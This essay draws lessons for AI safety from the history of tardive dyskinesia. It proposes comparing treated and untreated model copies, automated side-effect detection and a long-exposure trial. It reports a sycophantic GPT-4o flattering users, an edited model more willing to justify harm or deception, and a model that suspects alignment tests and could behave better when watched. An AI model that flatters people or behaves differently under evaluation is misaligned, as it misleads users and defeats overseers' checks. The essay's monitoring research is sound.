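The flattering version of GPT-4o was available for only a few days, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Some may have left a job or ended a relationship after the model encouraged them to. Restoring the old model would not reverse those decisions. The sycophantic behaviour is well documented, but it is unknown how many people acted on it or with what results.

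Longer use could change habits as well as single decisions. People might lose practice at a skill they have handed over to a model, or learn to expect agreement from everyone they consult. An organisation might dismiss the staff who used to do the work and lose the knowledge needed to train new ones. If it then found a fault in the model, it could restore the old version within a day and still need years to rebuild the team. These are plausible conjectures, and testing them would mean following people and organisations after the old model was restored.

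## Detecting late harm and proving its cause

Psychiatrists used D2 blockers for more than 20 years before their professional bodies warned them plainly about TD, even though the signs were often visible on patients' faces. The dates below come mainly from Friedman's *Historical Perspective on Movement Disorders* (2004) and from Brown and Funk's *Tardive Dyskinesia* (1986), a sociological study of why doctors were slow to accept the disorder.

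| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1952 | Psychiatrists in France start using chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic |
| 1957 | Schönecker describes lip-smacking that lasted up to 11 weeks after patients stopped the drug |
| 1959 | Sigwald and colleagues describe four women whose movements lasted more than two years after they stopped |
| 1964 | Faurbye and colleagues name the disorder and report it in 26% of treated patients with schizophrenia |
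| 1968 | George Crane, of the US National Institute of Mental Health, counts more than 500 cases in 21 papers |
| 1972 | A manufacturer first warns of TD in its package inserts, after a lawsuit |
| 1973 | Crane warns of TD in *Science*, and the FDA co-writes an editorial about it |
| 1979 | A task force of the American Psychiatric Association publishes its report |
| 2017 | The FDA approves the first treatments |

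Only 104 psychiatric patients in the United States had taken chlorpromazine in tests before its launch there. Within eight months of the launch, about two million people had received it. If 7.7% of patients developed tardive dyskinesia each year, as was later estimated, treating all 104 for a full year would have produced about eight cases of a disorder that nobody had yet described.

### Why acceptance was slow

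The neurologist George Paulson, who worked with Crane, gives a first-hand account in *Historical Comments on Tardive Dyskinesia* (2005). In 1967 he attended a workshop in St. Louis where doctors examined about a dozen patients. The chairman, an eminent neurologist, thought the movements were a kind of tic. Paulson and another neurologist walked round the wards and agreed that they were seeing something new. After the workshop, the psychiatrist Jonathan Cole prepared a press release to reassure the public. The neurologists heard that fewer than 100 cases had been published, but Crane's 1968 review found five times as many.

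In his 1973 article, Crane gave several reasons why doctors were slow to recognize tardive dyskinesia. Many patients took more than one drug, and many had brain disease or habitual movements of their own, so it was hard to blame a particular medicine. Doctors also didn't expect a side effect to persist, or even first appear, after the patient had stopped the drug. Crane also thought that healers find it hard to accept an illness they have caused. Paulson adds that Crane's manner didn't help. Colleagues considered him a zealot, and Paulson twice saw him walk uninvited through hospital wards, counting cases.

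Doctors also disagreed about what to count as TD. In one study of 293 inpatients that Brown and Funk cite, the prevalence of TD was 62.2% if mild movements counted and 6.9% if only the most severe did. Two careful doctors could therefore disagree about whether the same ward had a problem. Nathan Kline, a leading psychiatrist who had helped to introduce the drugs in America, called the disorder's incidence "negligible" in 1968, but by 1976 he considered the disorder extremely important.

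Brown and Funk accept that such difficulties explain the early ignorance, but they argue that the evidence was good enough by about 1970 and that later resistance came from a wish to protect the drugs, which had raised psychiatry's standing among doctors. *Minimization and overreaction to tardive dyskinesia* (1986) gives almost the opposite explanation, that psychiatry had not yet become fully medical. Both explanations fit the delay, so the delay is poor evidence for either. Crane's practical reasons are easier to verify, and they would have slowed even doctors with no professional stake in the answer.

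### Why treatment continued

Doctors had a strong reason to keep prescribing antipsychotics. As Friedman points out, they could not leave psychosis untreated and had no other effective drugs. Stopping the drug might bring the psychosis back without curing the tardive dyskinesia.

That reason doesn't excuse everything Brown and Funk describe. After Crane lectured at a well-known hospital on the need for lower doses, the average dose there went up. The American Psychiatric Association waited until 1985 to send all its members a letter about TD. One American lawsuit over the right to refuse treatment revealed that a hospital had told inspectors none of its patients had TD. A court-ordered study found TD in 25 to 40% of them.

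Some doctors also feared that patients who knew about the risk would refuse treatment. When Munetz and colleagues systematically told outpatients about TD, their hospital's research committee accused them of endangering seriously ill people. The informed patients relapsed no more often than the others.

Doctors were justified in continuing treatment because they had no alternative, but this did not excuse failing to examine patients or tell them about the risk. Similarly, an AI developer with only one effective safety measure might be right to keep using it, but would have no good reason not to look for late harm.

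### Cases that doctors see but don't record

Tardive dyskinesia is still not always recognised. In *Identifying the diagnostic gap of tardive dyskinesia*, Griffiths, Won and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 32,558 American adults who had taken antipsychotics for psychotic illnesses. They searched clinicians' notes on patients' behaviour and compared them with the diagnostic codes used for billing.

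| What the notes contained | Patients | Patients with a diagnostic code for TD |
|---|---|---|
| TD, by name | 610 | 56 (9.2%) |
| Only a description of movements associated with TD | 691 | 8 (1.2%) |
| Either | 1,301 | 64 (4.9%) |

The second row may overstate the problem, because hand-wringing or rocking can have other causes. The first row is less open to this doubt, because a clinician had written the name of the disorder. Some of the records date from before 2017, when fewer treatments were available after a formal diagnosis. Black patients had about half the odds of receiving a code compared with white patients, but Griffiths and colleagues could not adjust for insurance or access to care.

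Many more cases were probably never recorded in the notes. If a quarter of these patients had TD, the rate found in studies that examine every patient, there would have been about 8,100 cases, but only 1,301 were mentioned or suggested in the notes.

Recognising the movements doesn't always end the treatment either. The neurology reference MedLink cites a study in which patients took metoclopramide for an average of six more months after their movements began. It also describes a 79-year-old woman who had taken haloperidol for about five years after complaining of insomnia. She developed constant mouth movements and stopped the drug. Three months later her original doctor restarted it, for unclear reasons, and her head and feet began to shake.

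### The case against the drugs as the cause

The first premise of the argument from TD is that sustained D2 blockade causes the disorder in some patients. The main objection is that people with schizophrenia made similar movements before D2-blocking drugs existed. In 1919 the psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described patients who smacked and clicked their tongues and whose lips twitched rhythmically. Joseph and colleagues also cite English asylum records from 1845 to 1890 that suggest abnormal mouth and face movements in 28% of patients who would now meet the criteria for schizophrenia.

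These records are hard to interpret without film. Friedman notes that Kraepelin also considered abnormal pupils and low body temperature typical of the illness, and neither observation has held up. Some of the patients may have had syphilis of the brain, which can cause both psychosis and involuntary movements.

Studies of living patients who have never taken a D2 blocker are better evidence. Across 23 such studies with 2,340 people, the pooled prevalence of the movements was 7%. It was 3% in people in their first episode of psychosis and 17% in people with chronic illness. The movements were also more common in older people and in those whose psychosis had gone untreated for longer. However, none of the studies met the reviewers' standard for a low risk of bias.

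An older study by Owens and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the first premise. It compared 47 patients with chronic schizophrenia, whose psychiatric team had rejected antipsychotics for decades in favour of family therapy, with 364 treated patients at the same hospital. The rates and severity of abnormal movements were very similar in the two groups. Among the untreated patients, 35.4% had abnormal tongue movements and 28.1% had abnormal lip movements.

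With 47 untreated patients, though, a rate of 35% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the drugs could have caused a substantial increase in cases that the study was too small to detect. The treated patients were also slightly younger, and the drugs may have masked movements in some of them. Among the patients with the most severe movements, those on drugs were more likely to have severe writhing of the tongue. Owens and colleagues did not report which patients had lost their teeth, and tooth loss can itself cause chewing movements.

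The movements in untreated patients may also be less stable than TD. In India, McCreadie and colleagues examined 37 people with schizophrenia who had refused antipsychotics, then examined them again 18 months later. Seventeen had dyskinesia the first time and 13 the second, but only nine had it both times.

Among the studies that attribute tardive dyskinesia (TD) to long-term medication, Joseph and colleagues know of none that compared treated and untreated patients over an extended period. They suggest that in some people the drugs may bring on movements that the illness would have caused later anyway. Akkoc Altinok, Volkmer and colleagues (2026) raise the same possibility in *Clinical and neurobiological correlates of tardive dyskinesia in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*. In their sample, TD affected 10.6% of people who had had several episodes of psychosis and none of the 56 who had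 been ill for less than a year. This difference is consistent with either the drugs or the illness causing TD, because people who have been ill for longer have usually taken drugs for longer too.

### The case for the drugs as the cause

Friedman gives weight to the observation of a new syndrome by doctors who began practising before 1952, because they knew what untreated psychosis looked like. They could have misremembered, but a survey from 1955 and 1956 supports their observation. Among 5,704 patients at a large psychiatric hospital, it found only 35 with major disorders of irregular, dance-like movement, and doctors attributed all of these to a separate physical cause. The survey would have missed milder cases.

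Comparisons in nursing homes also suggest that antipsychotics cause dyskinesia. In one study of 270 residents, 42% of those who had taken the drugs had dyskinesia, compared with 18% of those who had never taken them. But doctors had chosen who received the drugs, and may have chosen residents who were more likely to have brain disease.

Metoclopramide provides a cleaner test because people take it for stomach problems rather than schizophrenia. *Management of Tardive Syndrome* (Factor, 2020) reports that of the 108 patients with tardive syndromes who had stopped their drugs, 95% did not have schizophrenia and 42% had taken anti-nausea drugs.

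In the insurance data that Merrill and colleagues studied, 20 of the 2,352 people who had taken metoclopramide but no older antipsychotic were later diagnosed with dyskinesia or a related disorder, or 8.5 per 1,000. Of the roughly 140,000 people who had taken neither, 229 were, or about 1.6 per 1,000. This fivefold difference does not account for age or other illnesses. Diabetes, a common reason for taking metoclopramide, was associated with three times the rate of these disorders even without the drug, so part of the difference is probably due to who takes the drug.

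Animal experiments avoid the problem that people who take antipsychotics already differ from people who don't. Every rat that Kinoshita and colleagues treated with haloperidol developed chewing movements, and schizophrenia can't explain them because rats don't have it. The chewing is an imperfect model of TD, however. Monkeys are a closer match to people, but Factor notes that the frequency and form of their movements vary between species.

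The best evidence from patients with psychosis that antipsychotics cause TD is the difference between the two generations of drugs. In the meta-analysis of 57 randomised trials, 6.5% of patients on first-generation drugs developed TD each year, compared with 2.6% of those on second-generation drugs. If the illness alone caused the movements, the two rates should be the same. If the patients were otherwise alike, about three fifths of the cases on the older drugs would not have occurred that year on the newer ones.

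This estimate is inexact because the trials included 86 groups on newer drugs and only 32 on older ones, so the comparison is partly between different trials. Factor cites a large American trial, CATIE, that found no difference between newer and older drugs, and a 2010 study that found little, with yearly rates of 5.3% and 6.6%. Friedman wrote in 2004 that the newer drugs had "almost certainly sounded the death knell" for TD, in an article that grew out of an event funded by Janssen, the maker of one of them. By 2020 Factor thought that the number of new cases might be rising, because doctors were prescribing the newer drugs much more widely.

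### How much weight premise 1 can bear

The evidence that D2 blockers raise the risk of TD is strong. The nursing-home studies, the studies of metoclopramide and of animals, and the randomised trials each have different weaknesses, and psychiatric illness cannot explain all their results.

The share of cases that the drugs cause is much less certain. About 25% of people who have taken D2 blockers have the movements. Subtracting the 7% found in never-medicated patients leaves 18 percentage points, which would make the drugs responsible for roughly seven cases in ten. Subtracting the 17% found in chronic illness instead leaves 8 points, or about one case in three. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the comparison group, and neither figure is reliable, because the studies covered different people and the drugs mask some cases.

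It is also uncertain whether the drugs create the disorder or bring it forward. Suppose a drug causes a patient to develop the movements at 50 instead of 70. A trial that followed such patients from age 45 to 55 would find a clear effect, but a comparison at age 75 would find none. This would still be a real, late harm, because the patient would have had 20 extra years of involuntary movements.

Premise 1 can therefore support the claim that a useful treatment may do late harm that short trials miss, but not a precise figure for how much harm it does. Psychiatrists lost the chance to measure that when they gave the drugs to nearly everyone with schizophrenia, which left few untreated patients for comparison.

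### Comparing copies of a model

An AI developer can easily keep an untreated comparison group. The developer copies a model, applies an intervention to one copy, and otherwise treats both the same. The two copies have the same history, unlike people who do and don't take metoclopramide. If one copy later behaves worse, the developer can repeat the experiment from the same starting point.

The experiment needs several treated and untreated copies because training involves chance. Two copies that learn from the same data in a different order can end up behaving differently, so a difference between one treated copy and one untreated copy proves little. With four copies of each kind, the probability that every treated copy would behave worse than every untreated one is 1 in 70 if the intervention has no effect. With three of each, it is 1 in 20.

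Where privacy rules allow it, developers can also keep complete logs of what a model received and produced, whereas Griffiths and colleagues had to rely on whatever clinicians had written down. A developer who discovers a new kind of harm can search the logs for its first appearance.

### A method for finding unexpected side effects

A comparison between copies is useful only if somebody measures the behaviour that has changed. Most tests cover behaviours that their designers already had in mind. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a method that starts from the models' answers instead. It has five steps:

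1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups by subject, and have the original and the changed model answer the same prompts.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe, in words, how the two models differ.
3. Give that description to another language model, together with new answers from the same group. Without knowing which model wrote each answer, it scores how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
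4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance. Because the method tests many descriptions at once, a statistical correction limits the expected share of false ones among those it keeps to 5%.
5. Merge similar descriptions and summarise the themes that recur.

Using new answers in the third step makes the method more than a brainstorming exercise. A language model can almost always produce some description of 20 pairs of texts, but a description that fits only those texts won't help anyone sort new ones.

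Pope and colleagues first tested the method on changes they had made themselves. They instructed a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as an attitude or personality trait, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tested each persona four times, using only prompts about other subjects. In every run, at least one description matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced a match.

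That is a good result on a fairly easy problem. An explicit instruction can change many answers at once, whereas a late side effect may change very few. A run also counted as a success if any one of up to 35 descriptions was right, and the judge checking for a match knew the answer. In a real audit, someone would have to decide which of the 35 mattered.

The researchers then studied three real interventions. The first trained a Llama model on examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The second edited ten facts directly in a model's weights. The third was an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs, with the number of descriptions tested at the top of each column.

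| Intervention | Prompts about personality and values (135) | Prompts about people and social groups (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

In the most striking case, several of the edited model's answers drifted towards Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places. For example, it tended to describe entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test of personality and values detected almost no change, because the differences appeared only when the model wrote at length.

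The unlearning result shows that detecting a side effect can depend on the choice of prompts. The method found nothing on questions about personality and values, but on prompts about people and social groups, the model that had unlearned Harry Potter more often left blanks or got facts wrong. This effect was mild, and an audit using only the personality and values questions would have missed it.

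Pope and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures and that it evaluates single answers, not long conversations. It also compares two models at only one point in time, so a developer looking for late harm would have to repeat the comparison as both copies keep learning. Each description costs about nine cents, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for small models.

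### What is harder with models

Doctors debating the cause of tardive dyskinesia could see the abnormal movements. Nobody knows what the first sign of a late harm in an AI model would look like, or whether there would be a single characteristic sign. A model might become slightly worse at admitting uncertainty, and only in one language. There are so many possible changes that some will appear by chance, so a developer who finds one has to confirm it on new data, as in the method's third and fourth steps.

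Developers also often replace a leading model within months, whereas a patient may take the same antipsychotic for 20 years. This limits the harm that any one model can accumulate, but it also splits the evidence of harm across models. If five successive models go through the same kind of training and each shows a small fault, evaluators who assess each model separately may dismiss the fault every time. Developers should therefore keep records for each training method as well as each model, much as doctors track a class of drugs.

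A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Similarly, Brown and Funk note that patients can restrain their movements when they know someone is watching.

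An untreated copy only partly solves this problem. If both copies behave well when a situation looks like a test, comparing them will show no difference, even if one is worse in ordinary use. An intervention could also make a model better at recognising tests, which would make the treated copy look safer than it is. The best check is to use logs to compare how the copies behaved in real conversations.

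### A long-exposure trial

No published trial seems to have kept an intervention running for months on a model that keeps learning, with untreated copies for comparison, and then withdrawn it. The trial sketched below would test a filter on a product that learns from its users, but the same design would also suit an instruction or a steering vector.

| Arm | Filter | Learning | What the arm is for |
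|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Always on | On | Measures the effect of long exposure |
| Intermittent | On for 100 updates, then off for 100 | On | Shows whether breaks help or do harm |
| Control | Off | On | Shows what learning does without the filter |
| Frozen | Always on | Off | Shows changes that come from users and not from the model |

**Exposure.** Each learning arm has at least four copies, all from the same checkpoint. The developer assigns users to copies at random and keeps them there, so each copy learns from its own users. The trial lasts 2,000 updates, which would take about 14 months at one update every five hours, the pace of Cursor's Composer. Before the trial starts, the developer decides what level of harm would end it early and tells users they are taking part.

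**Outcomes.** The developer chooses a few main measures in advance, such as the share of unsafe answers, and doesn't change them. Every 250 updates, the developer also uses the method of Pope and colleagues to look for differences nobody predicted. The developer must hide which arm each answer came from, because this information can bias the people or models grading the answers. In a review of TD treatments that Brown and Funk cite, 59.7% of patients improved in single-blind studies but only 37.5% in double-blind ones.

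**Withdrawal.** At several points, the developer duplicates the copies and switches the filter off in some of the duplicates, first with learning paused and then with learning resumed. It is also worth switching the filter *on* in duplicates from the control arm. This separates what the filter does today from what it has done to the model over time, as in these invented results for the share of unsafe answers:

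| History of the copy | Filter off today | Filter on today |
|---|---|---|
| Learned without the filter | 4% | 1% |
| Learned with the filter | 9% | 2% |

A developer who watched only the live product would see unsafe answers rise from 1% to 2%, still below the 4% that the model gave with no filter. The left column shows that long exposure added five percentage points of unsafe answers, most of which the filter hides. The developer would need about 2,300 answers from each group to tell 1% from 2% reliably, which is easy to arrange. The number of copies is a greater constraint, because even 10,000 answers from one copy are evidence about only that copy.

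The number of copies matters even more if the harm resembles TD and affects only some of them. If a quarter of copies are susceptible, a trial with four treated copies has a 32% chance of including no susceptible ones, and it would then find nothing however long it ran. With 12 treated copies, the chance falls to 3%.
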